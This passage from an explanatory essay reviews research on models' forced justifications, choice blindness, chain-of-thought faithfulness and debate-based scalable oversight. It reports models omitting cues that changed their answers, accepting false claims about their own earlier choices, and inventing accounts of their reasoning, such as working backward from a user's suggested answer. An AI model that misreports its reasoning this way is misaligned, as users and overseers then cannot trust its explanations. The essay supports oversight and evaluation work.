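(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

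When its answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after opposing advice by about 2.6 times as much, on average, as a Bayesian update would have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37% and it would switch answers. It barely overreacted to advice that agreed with it. Even when the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

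The next table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the correct value, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | +21 | 0 |
| Agrees | +9 | +5 |
| Disagrees | +9 | −30 |

Hiding the first answer made Gemma's confidence almost perfect when there was no advice. But it made Gemma's confidence worse when the advice contradicted that answer, because attachment to the answer had been offsetting an overreaction to the advice. A model that can't see an earlier answer of its own may therefore be especially easy to mislead with a one-sided argument. Ni's experiment in the first section fits this pattern, since Qwen read a single false argument with no earlier answer in view and got most of the questions wrong.

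### Rules for separating the advocate from the judge

None of these experiments tests counterfactual prompting exactly, where a model argues for an assigned answer to a factual question and then judges it. GPT-4o wrote arguments about a matter of opinion, and the experiments on ownership and attachment used factual questions with answers that came without arguments. The rules below are therefore partly inferences.

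| Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ask for the verdict in a fresh conversation | Mostly inferred. Researchers tested hiding an earlier answer, but not removing an argument. |
| Present the arguments as someone else's | Tested for bare answers. Inferred for arguments. |
| Argue for every plausible answer | Tested in people. Tested in models for both confidence scores and verdicts, with mixed results. |
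| Vary the order of the arguments | Tested with GPT-3.5, where it improved confidence scores on most datasets. |

A fresh conversation is certain to give an independent verdict if the user leaves out the arguments and turns off any memory feature, but the model then can't consider any useful points they contained. If the user pastes the arguments back in, the new conversation removes only the signs that the model wrote them. This gives only partial protection, since the user-supplied essays about Putin still changed GPT-4o's ratings.

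Crediting the arguments to someone else should counter the ownership bias and the attachment to earlier answers. The credit is also accurate if the arguments came from a separate conversation. When the user wants a confidence score, the target answer should likewise go in the user's message and be called "the answer", not "your answer".

Telling the judge that each writer had to defend an assigned side probably helps, because the judge then has no reason to treat the existence of an argument as a sign that somebody believes it. But this is an inference, and participants in the second experiment by Ross and colleagues believed their explanations more even though they knew the outcome was hypothetical. Telling the judge to ignore an argument is not enough either, as the Putin ratings show.

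Arguing for every plausible answer protects against the overreaction to disagreement, because no argument goes unopposed. It improved the model confidence scores in Li and colleagues' tests on most datasets, but in Fang and colleagues' small test, a model judge that had to pick an answer did worse with more candidates. It is therefore safer to argue for only two or three candidates when a model must pick one.

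For the question about Greenland and the Congo, a prompt that follows these rules could read:

> Which has the larger area, Greenland or the Democratic Republic of the Congo? Two writers were each assigned one of these answers and had to argue for it, whatever they believed. Their arguments are below. Explain which answer is correct, then give your verdict.

The user sends this in a new conversation, then in a second one with the arguments in the opposite order. A third conversation contains only the question. It's best to run all three on the same day and the same account, because Lehr and colleagues noticed in pilot runs that GPT-4o's ratings varied between days and accounts.

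If the judge's verdict depends on the order of the arguments, they haven't settled the question. If the judge answers the Congo in both orders but Greenland when given only the question, something in the arguments changed its answer. Here that would probably be the two areas given in the case for the Congo, which the user can look up.

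## Telling whether a justification is invented

A reader can answer the question about Greenland and the Congo by looking up their areas, but this doesn't show whether the rest of an argument is good. A justification can go wrong in three ways, and a reader can detect only one of them with a reference book.

Rome is further north than New York, at 41.9 degrees north to New York's 40.7, though people might guess New York because its winters are colder. A model told to argue that New York is further north might write any of the following sentences.

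| Fault | Sentence in the case for New York | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "New York lies at about 43 degrees north." | It lies at 40.7 degrees. |
| Irrelevant fact | "New York lies further north than Madrid." | This is true, but so does Rome. |
| False account | "I chose New York after comparing the two latitudes." | The user chose New York. |

False or irrelevant facts weaken the case for New York. A false account of how the model reached its answer doesn't affect the strength of that case, but it misleads anyone who wants to know the actual process.

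Readers who know that a justification was forced won't mistake it for an account of the model's reasons, just as they wouldn't take a lawyer's closing speech as an account of how the lawyer reached an opinion. Without that context, the justification can mislead them. A user may paste the paragraph into a document without the instruction that produced it, or store the answer and the argument in a dataset without the prompt. If the user wrote the opening words of the reply, the answer appears in the transcript as the model's own from the start. And if someone later asks in the same chat, "Why did you choose New York?", the model may describe a choice it never made.

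### Defending a choice the model never made

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has switched what they chose. In the original experiments, people picked one of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped it for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried something similar on fifteen language models. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better response in each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

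One reversal comes from an earlier pilot, in which DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 such swaps. The model had picked Response B, saying that the response tried to "refocus the conversation on practical steps", and had called Response A vague and repetitive. After the user said it had preferred A, the model praised A for addressing the request for specific information and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

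In these trials the model's first answer and its reasons were still in the conversation, so it could catch the swap by rereading them. Wu therefore ran another version in which the first reply was only the letter of the chosen response. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though that letter still contradicted the user. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six caught nearly every swap with or without their earlier reasons.

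Wu concludes that some models catch a swap by comparing it with the text of their earlier reply, not by monitoring their own preferences. The result for R1 fits that conclusion. But the user also asked for reasons in favour of the rejected response, so a model may have complied without correcting the premise, which would still give readers of the transcript a false account.

Open pressure worked far better than a false reminder. In another condition, the user left the model's choice unchanged but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across the thirteen models with clean data was 91.4%. A model that gives way like this has at least changed its answer, so its new justification need not be false, as long as it mentions the user's objection.

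Wu also tested 50 people on the same kind of task, with four swaps each, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. That is about sixty times the rate for the better models, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The participants saw only the swapped response, under a heading that said they had selected it, while the models had the whole exchange in their context.

The 91% also overstates how often people made up a reason. Of the 182 explanations people gave after an unnoticed swap, 42 drew on details of the swapped response. Another 69 drew on the response they had originally chosen, as if they partly remembered it, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. So people clearly invented a reason in about 23% of the unnoticed swaps.

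The pairs in these tests had no correct answer, and both people and models gave up weak preferences more easily than we would expect them to give up a known fact. Wu found that models accepted swaps more often when their first preference was weak. Still, the results are a good reason to label arguments written on request. A line such as "written on request to defend New York" is easy to add at the top of the paragraph. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stopped favoring an earlier answer when the prompt credited that answer to another model, which suggests that such labels do affect models. Nobody seems to have tested whether a label also stops a model from inventing an account of how it reached the answer.

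### Explanations that omit the cue

Models also give false accounts of answers they did choose. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) defines a faithful chain of thought as one whose stated steps match the reasoning the model used. Researchers can't read that reasoning directly, so they usually plant a cue in the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the explanation mentions it.

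*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), was an early demonstration of invented justifications. Some of its prompts contained worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and others suggested an answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations. The models instead gave reasons related to the question.

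Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning models also often fail to mention a cue that changed their answer, even though they write out much more of their working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong option. A written cue changed the answer to that option in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning text acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size made little difference. The table shows how the share varied with the cue and the method of counting.

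| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

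The two columns differ mainly because the keyword method counted any text that mentioned the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a cue in passing without revealing how much it affected the answer. Any percentage quoted from the table therefore needs to be accompanied by the method used to obtain it.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, models were least likely to acknowledge the cue that most resembles counterfactual prompting, a claim that they had already given the answer. This result calls for some caution because the claim changed the answer in only 650 of about 6,000 trials, or 11%. Suppose a model would change its answer on 6% of questions even without the cue, and a third of those changes landed on the suggested option. Then two of the 11 percentage points would have nothing to do with the cue, but the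 researchers would still count the model as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a newer replication from Redwood Research, reports experiments on thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, with an automated system doing most of the work. Every model still followed some wrong cues, although Anthropic had written that its recent models practically no longer did. In one condition, the researchers wrote "The answer is (X)" as the model's earlier reply, then asked it to explain its reasoning without anchoring on that reply. This is nearly the same as starting the model's reply for it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the planted answer, its reasoning almost never mentioned where the answer had come from.

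The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But they and the newest Claude models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgments. Faithfulness ratings also depended on which model was judging. Claude 3 Opus rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did, based on the same transcripts. The post's author is about 85% confident in its basic conclusions.

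#### What the visible answer leaves out

Many users never read the reasoning text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where one of the twelve models had followed the cue, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 visible answers.

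When the cue was a supposed earlier answer, the keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 72.2% of cases, and in neither the reasoning nor the visible answer in roughly 17%. A reader of the visible answer would therefore have found a sign of the cue in about one case in nine. Keyword matching is crude, however. One of the keywords was "consistent", which a model might easily write about the evidence, and long reasoning texts are more likely than short answers to contain any given word.

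Reading the reasoning, where the provider shows it, can therefore help a user tell whether an assignment or hint influenced an answer. It's best to copy the prompt along with the answer, since the answer alone probably won't reveal the cue.

#### Omitting a cause and inventing one

Models acknowledge cues much more often when the cues are wrong. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in under 2%. In the Redwood experiments, all thirty models also acknowledged wrong cues more often, by a median of 34 percentage points.

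Part of that gap arises because a model is given a correct cue only on questions it first got wrong, and it may get some of those right on a second try without help. When the researchers asked such questions several times without a cue, Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. After they dropped every question that a model ever got right without a cue, the median gap narrowed to 19 points.

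The rest may arise because a model pointed to the right answer can often find sound reasoning for it, and that reasoning supports the answer without the cue. A forced justification of a correct answer can also lack any sign that a user picked the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every such omission as unfaithful. A model performs many computations in parallel, so any account of them in ordinary sentences has to condense them and leave some out. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds a reason why models leave out cues in particular. A model writes down an intermediate result, such as a converted number, because it needs to refer to it later. A hint is already in the prompt, and repeating it doesn't produce a new result.

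These are good arguments against treating an omission as deceit, but they don't cover a model that names a cause that played no part. An explanation for New York that leaves out the user's instruction is incomplete, while one that says the model compared the latitudes when it didn't is false, however much compression we allow. Tests with planted cues mostly measure omission, so their percentages don't measure how often models invent a cause.

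### Working backward from the answer

Researchers need some view of a model's computation to catch an invented cause. Anthropic's researchers got a partial view in 2025 by tracing which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to each word it wrote. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents a recognisable concept, such as a number or a place. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's summary of the work, describes how the model added 36 and 59. It estimated the rough size of the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two. When a user asked how it had got 95, the model gave a false account, describing the standard method of carrying the 1. According to the summary, the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

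The second example is closer to counterfactual prompting. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8. Tracing showed that it had worked backward from the user's answer, getting 0.8 by dividing 4 by the 5 it would multiply by in the next step.

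The researchers tested this in two ways. When they suppressed the features involved, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its calculation to reach the new one. They also tried a problem that required the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, unlike the sum in the first problem. It did not reason backward there, and calculated 8 every time, whatever the user suggested.

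A forced justification also works backward from the answer, which is fine when everyone knows it. The cosine calculation was misleading because it appeared to work forward from the question. It also contained an error that anyone with a calculator could have caught, since the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76.

These cases don't show that models usually reason backward. The researchers chose examples where their method worked, and it captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. Understanding what it captured on one prompt took a few hours of human effort. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also fairly small and now old.

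### Four checks on a justification

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it examined treat chain of thought as a technique for interpreting models. It recommends verifying a chain of thought before relying on it, for example by having a second model check it or by changing something and observing the effect. People using a chatbot can't trace its internal features, but they can do simple versions of both checks.

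The checks worth doing depend on the purpose. Someone deciding between Rome and New York needs to find the false and irrelevant facts, but can ignore how the model came to write them. If the aim is to learn why a model gave an answer, a forced justification shouldn't be used as evidence, and the researcher should study the model's answers to the plain question instead.

#### Verify each factual claim

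A user can check a justification by splitting it into separate claims and looking each one up, or by asking a model about each in a new conversation. An open question such as "At what latitude does New York lie?" is safer than a leading one such as "Is it true that New York lies at about 43 degrees north?" The leading question suggests an answer, and the experiments above used this kind of cue to change models' answers.

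This catches false facts. In the snowballing experiment from the first section, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims when it saw them separately, so even the model that wrote a claim can often detect the error. At that rate, a justification with a single false claim would still pass 13% of the time. Long arguments have the opposite problem. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, an argument made of ten true claims has a

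1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of at least one false alarm. A rejected claim is therefore a reason to look in a reliable source, not a reason to throw out the argument.

The check doesn't catch irrelevant facts or anything the argument leaves out. It would pass the sentence about Madrid. Many of the wrong answers from Jung and colleagues' method were based on factual explanations, so fact-checking would not have exposed them. If a model has firmly learned a false claim, it will also confirm that claim in a new conversation, so an outside source is better.

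A model's own token probabilities seem to be a poor guide to which claims it has invented. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The average probability per token was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in incorrect ones, with heavy overlap, and the five invented answers with the highest averages scored about 0.95. The model was very small and gave short answers. In a forced justification the signal may be weaker still, because the assigned answer makes a false supporting claim more probable.

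No published study appears to have measured how well claim-by-claim checking works on forced justifications. The evidence for this kind of checking comes from false claims that models wrote to support their own mistakes.

#### Remove the conclusion and ask what follows

The user deletes every phrase that states the assigned answer, gives the remaining statements to a model in a new conversation, and asks which answer they support. The prompt should explicitly allow "none". If the argument is sound, the model should be able to infer the assigned answer from the statements.

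The new model may already know the answer and ignore the statements. Replacing the names with letters prevents this. The argument from Madrid becomes "City X lies further north than City Z. Does it follow that City X lies further north than City Y?" A model that can't rely on its memory of the map should see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

This check catches irrelevant facts but not false ones, so a factual check is still needed. "City X lies at 43 degrees north and City Y at 41.9" supports City X, although the first figure is wrong for New York, the city that X stands for. The check also works badly when the evidence only makes an answer more likely. Colder winters make it somewhat more likely that a city lies further north, but a model asked for a strict implication would dismiss them.

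Researchers have tested something related but not the check itself. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a second model read a question, the first model's reasoning and its answer, then predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. In one set of tests, the original question contained a cue and the changed version didn't. They compared this prediction with one made from the answer alone. If *s* is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the reasoning contributes

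s(with reasoning) − s(without reasoning).

A score of 1 means the reasoning helped the reader predict the model's behavior, and −1 means it misled the reader. By this measure, larger models did not explain themselves more faithfully than smaller ones until the researchers trained them to.

Their test keeps the conclusion and removes the reasoning, while the check described here does the reverse. It therefore detects false accounts but shows little about whether the facts support the answer. Users can easily apply the same idea. If a paragraph suggests that the model believes New York is further north than Rome, users can ask it directly which city is further north. If it answers Rome, the paragraph gave a false impression of the model's belief, however good the argument was.

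The implication check in Jung and colleagues' method is more closely related. It improved accuracy, but only as part of a larger procedure for true-or-false statements.

#### Look for the same evidence on both sides

With a justification for each candidate, the user can list the facts in each and mark the ones that appear in both. A fact that is true of both cities, such as lying near the 41st parallel, can't help the user choose between them. DeepSeek-V3's reversal is a subtler case, in which the same point is presented as a strength in one justification and a weakness in the other. Here it helps to rewrite the point in neutral words, such as "Response B changes the direction of the conversation", and then ask which answer it favours.

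This catches evidence that a model can use to argue for either answer, including many irrelevant facts. It misses irrelevant facts that only one side uses, such as the sentence about Madrid, which would probably appear only in the case for New York. It also misses false facts that only one side uses.

It can also cast doubt on good evidence. Both cases might include the correct latitudes, with the case for New York resting on the false claim that 40.7 is further north than 41.9. The latitudes settle the question, and the error is in how one side interpreted them. A shared fact is therefore worth examining more closely before the user discards it.

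This check has little support. Hase and Potts cite 2019 work by Camburu and colleagues, who got earlier models to write contradictory explanations by changing the prompt in ways that should not have mattered. They also describe tests that reverse a comparison, asking whether A is less than B and then whether B is greater than A. A user can do the same by asking whether New York is north of Rome and, in another conversation, whether Rome is south of New York. If the model answers yes to one and no to the other, at least one of its explanations defends a false answer. These tests show that contradictions occur, but they don't measure how often shared evidence identifies the wrong answer.

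#### Ask again and compare

Finally, the user can repeat the request in several new conversations and see which reasons recur. A figure that changes each time is probably invented, as when the model gives New York's latitude as 43 degrees, then 42, then 44.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment that shows both the use and the limits of this. The researchers asked two models to "secretly choose" one of ten numbered options without writing it down, and later asked which they had chosen. The answers were spread across the ten options because the models had never settled on one. A user who asked only once would have received a definite number and might have mistaken it for a report of an earlier choice.

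In another version, the researchers wrote a choice into the conversation and labelled it as secret. The models then gave that choice a probability of about 99.9%. When the researchers let a model pick an option by random sampling and added the result to the history, the model repeated it in about 99% of later continuations. Because a model so reliably repeats an answer already in the text, even one picked by chance, asking again in the same conversation tests little more than whether the model can read its earlier reply, and only new conversations give independent evidence.

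Asking the question repeatedly without assigning an answer helps to test for a false account. If the model answers Rome every time, it probably didn't arrive at New York by itself. A few repetitions can't prove this, though. A model that picks New York one time in five will answer Rome five times in a row about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Over fourteen runs, the chance of seeing only Rome falls to about 4%.

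The check misses the repeated errors described in the first section, such as a latitude of 43 degrees that the model gives in every conversation. Correct claims can also fail the comparison, because a model may choose different true facts each time. The selection of claims can vary, but the content of a claim should stay the same when it reappears.

This check has the most direct evidence of the four, including Tan and colleagues' tests, but all of it is about the answers rather than the arguments for them.

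## Putting assigned arguments before a human or model judge

All four checks rely on the reader, who may not be able to do them. The answer may depend on a long contract they have no time to study, or on mathematics they can't follow. This is the problem researchers call scalable oversight, which is how a person, or a weaker model, can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

Hearing the best case for each side could make a judge's job easier. Suppose a model argues that a tenant can end an 80-page lease early, and quotes clause 12. A judge who sees only that argument has to search the rest of the lease for exceptions. If a second model has to argue that the tenant must stay, it may find and quote an exception in clause 31, and the judge then has only two clauses to compare.

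Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI. The method works only if true arguments tend to beat false ones before a judge who can't check everything.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers that the user assigns. In assigned consultancy, a single advocate argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. In open consultancy, the single advocate chooses its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied all three and added open debate, where one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. In these debates the advocates answer each other, whereas in counterfactual multi-agent debate each answers a critic.

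*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares everyday chatbot use to consultancy, since a single model argues for an answer and a person who knows less decides whether to accept it. Strictly, this is open consultancy, because the user normally lets the model choose the answer.

In assigned consultancy, a judge who always sides with the advocate will be right half the time. In open consultancy, the same judge will be right as often as the advocate is, which was 84% of the time on the text questions where Kenton and colleagues gave the judge and the advocate the same information. Debate can therefore beat assigned consultancy without being very useful, and Kenton and colleagues accept that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

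### Measuring the truth advantage

The truth advantage is how much more often an advocate wins when its assigned answer is true. It equals *T* − *F*, where *T* is the share of judges who side with an advocate of the true answer and *F* is the share who side with an advocate of a false one. *T* and *F* are like the two survival rates in the earlier probability calculation, except that an argument now has to convince a judge instead of surviving a critic.

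When true and false assignments are equally common, the judge's accuracy is

½T + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(T − F).

The truth advantage is therefore twice the accuracy minus one. The same formula holds when two copies of one model debate, where the advocate of the false answer wins whenever the advocate of the true answer loses. If the judge is 75% accurate, the truth advantage is 50 percentage points.

Some of that advantage may come from what the judge already knew. A judge who is right 60% of the time without hearing any arguments would produce an advantage of 20 points even if they had no effect. To find out what the arguments contribute, we need to compare the result with the judge's unaided accuracy.

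### The experiments of 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the advocates could read the story. They could quote it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with the same limit of 900 words in total.

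The advocates in the main comparison were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the researchers generated 16 versions and kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies.

| What the judge got | Accuracy, model judges | Accuracy, human judges | Truth advantage, model judges | Truth advantage, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
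| Question only | 48% | 60% | −4 | 20 |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% | 8 | 56 |
| Debate | 76% | 88% | 52 | 76 |

The judges in the first row heard no advocate, so the truth advantage there reflects only their own guesses. Debate increased it by 56 points for both human and model judges. Consultancy increased it by 36 points for humans but only 12 for models.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of cases that human judges got wrong. In debates, the most common reason was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. In consultancies, the most common reason was that the judge failed to get the key quotations from an advocate defending the wrong answer. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

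#### More persuasive advocates

To compare many advocates, Khan and colleagues gave each one an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall. Judges were also more accurate when they heard more persuasive debaters.

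In consultancy, by contrast, selecting for persuasiveness helped advocates of wrong answers more than advocates of right ones, and the judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for right answers, so there was more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. A consultant's judge has to notice a misleading argument without an opposing debater to expose it.

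These results depend on the verified quotations. The researchers point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way of knowing. Few questions people ask a chatbot come with a text that determines the answer and a program that checks quotations from it.

#### When the judge has the same information

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, but did much less well when compared with judges answering the questions themselves.

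When only the advocates could read the story or article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All the judges did better when they could read the text themselves. On text questions where advocates and judges had the same information, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small improvement and Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as both advocate and judge, was less accurate on these questions after a debate than when it answered directly.

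Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict tended to make them less accurate or make no difference. Fang and colleagues' judge gave its verdict before its reasons, but this result makes it less likely that the order explains why bare justifications helped it so little.

#### When the advocate chooses

The most useful comparison was between open consultancy and open debate, in both of which the advocate chose its own answer. In open consultancy, the judges agreed with the advocate about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected its wrong answers much more often, but also rejected a few more of its right ones.

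An invented example shows how this can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the advocate chooses correctly 84% of the time. If an open consultancy judge follows it 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the judge's accuracy is

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 ≈ 77%.

If an open debate judge follows right choices 85% of the time and wrong ones 60%, accuracy is

0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.40 ≈ 78%.

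The second judge catches four times as many of the advocate's errors. If a missed error has serious consequences, this judge may be more useful than its one-point gain in accuracy indicates.

Kenton and colleagues also found that consultants misled judges more often with wrong answers they had chosen themselves than with assigned ones. They suspect that the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers at random will overstate how well a judge can catch the errors models make on their own.

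### Showing people both sides

In a simpler arrangement, the reader sees a written argument for each answer, and the writers don't respond to each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this with 192 people, who each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. All of them could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, but half first read a model's arguments for both answers. Everyone knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers chose questions so that its own answer was right on three of the four.

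People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not. The researchers found no overall benefit from the arguments, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model.

The arguments did make people less deferential. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds people assigned to its answer by about five, but only by about three if they had read both arguments. A person who began undecided would end at 83% in the first case and 74% in the second. On questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. But their stated probabilities were less well calibrated, so Recchia and colleagues can't recommend the method as a general improvement.

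In a second study, people still deferred to GPT-4 when they could look things up. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### True and false answers in conversation

Jones and colleagues provide newer evidence from four experiments and 3,563 conversations. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, who had to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, for up to five minutes. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

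This is assigned consultancy, except that the judges didn't know about the assignment. The instructions told them only that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

The table shows how often the advisor persuaded participants who had started with the other answer. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about the question the participant had been least sure of, while in the fourth it was about one they had answered confidently.

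| Advisor and conversation | Won with the true answer | Won with a false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, first conversation (experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% | 27 |
| GPT-4.5, last conversation (experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | −6 |
| GPT-5, last conversation (experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Another participant, last conversation (experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 32 |

The negative figure could easily be due to chance, and the one for GPT-5 just misses statistical significance. The researchers also combined the first and last conversations with models from all the experiments, leaving out last conversations that were always about false answers. In these combined results, the advisors won 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones.

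Most of the variation came from how confident people were beforehand. The truth advantage was about one point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%, because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. Advisors defending a false answer won over an estimated 82% of people who were right with 50% confidence, but 60% of those who were right with 90% confidence. People who were confident and wrong resisted the truth only a little more than people who were unsure and wrong.

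So the truth had an advantage mainly when the judge already knew something, but knowledge alone doesn't seem to explain it. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message naming the assigned answer, without any argument. Among those who got no feedback on their answers, true messages succeeded 25% of the time and false ones 32%, compared with 81% and 48% in conversation. Talking to the advisor may have given confident people a chance to find the flaw in its argument.

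That offers limited reassurance to someone who asks a chatbot because they don't know the answer. In the first experiment, people answered 51% of the final questions correctly before talking to GPT-4.5 and 47% afterwards.

#### Truth or the advocate's own belief

The experiments can't separate true answers from answers that the model would have given anyway. An advocate may argue better for the answer it would give if asked neutrally. If that explains the advantage, the side arguing for the wrong answer will have it on the repeated errors that assigned answers are meant to expose.

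Human advisors answered the questions themselves before being assigned a side. When they argued against their own answer, they won 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, they won 56% and 43% of the time, respectively. Much of the human truth advantage may therefore come from people's difficulty in defending answers they think are false. However, people who defended a true answer did about as well if they had first got the question wrong (57%) as if they had got it right (55%). So they could win without believing their argument, but it is unknown whether models can too.

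### When the advocate concedes

Advocates sometimes admitted that the other answer was right, even though Jones and colleagues had told them to persuade. Models did this in 4.0% of all conversations, including 8.0% of those where they were assigned a false answer but only one of the 1,467 where they were assigned a true one.

Nearly half of the models' concessions came on one question. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the participant has to say when it was half its final size. The answer is day nine. GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day five. As with the self-defeating algebra arguments described earlier, the false answer was hard to defend without an obvious contradiction.

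Models were also more likely to concede when the participant resisted. When assigned a false answer, the model conceded in 11.0% of conversations where the participant had started with the other answer and in 2.6% where the participant had already agreed with the assigned one. But models made about a fifth of their concessions in their first message, so the participant's objections can't explain all of them.

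Models that conceded nearly always lost the argument. When the participant had started with the other answer, models won 71% of the time if they held their position and 8% if they conceded. Concessions therefore lower *F* and hardly affect *T*, which increases the measured truth advantage.

Only 12 of the 677 conversations in the combined analysis included a concession, but they affected the size of the truth advantage. If about half of the 677 had false assignments, removing these 12, which the advocate almost always lost, would raise *F* from 71% to about 73% and reduce the advantage from ten points to eight. In the researchers' statistical model, removing them lowered the effect of truth from 0.55 to 0.43 in log-odds, which fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The truth advantage still increased with confidence, and this trend became slightly stronger.

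Whether to remove conversations in which the advocate concedes depends on the question. A concession can be how the truth prevails, as when a participant raises an objection the advocate cannot answer. Removing such conversations discards some of the participants who argued best, so Jones and colleagues treat the reduced estimate as a lower bound. The reduced estimate is the right one, though, for predicting the effect of an advocate that never concedes.

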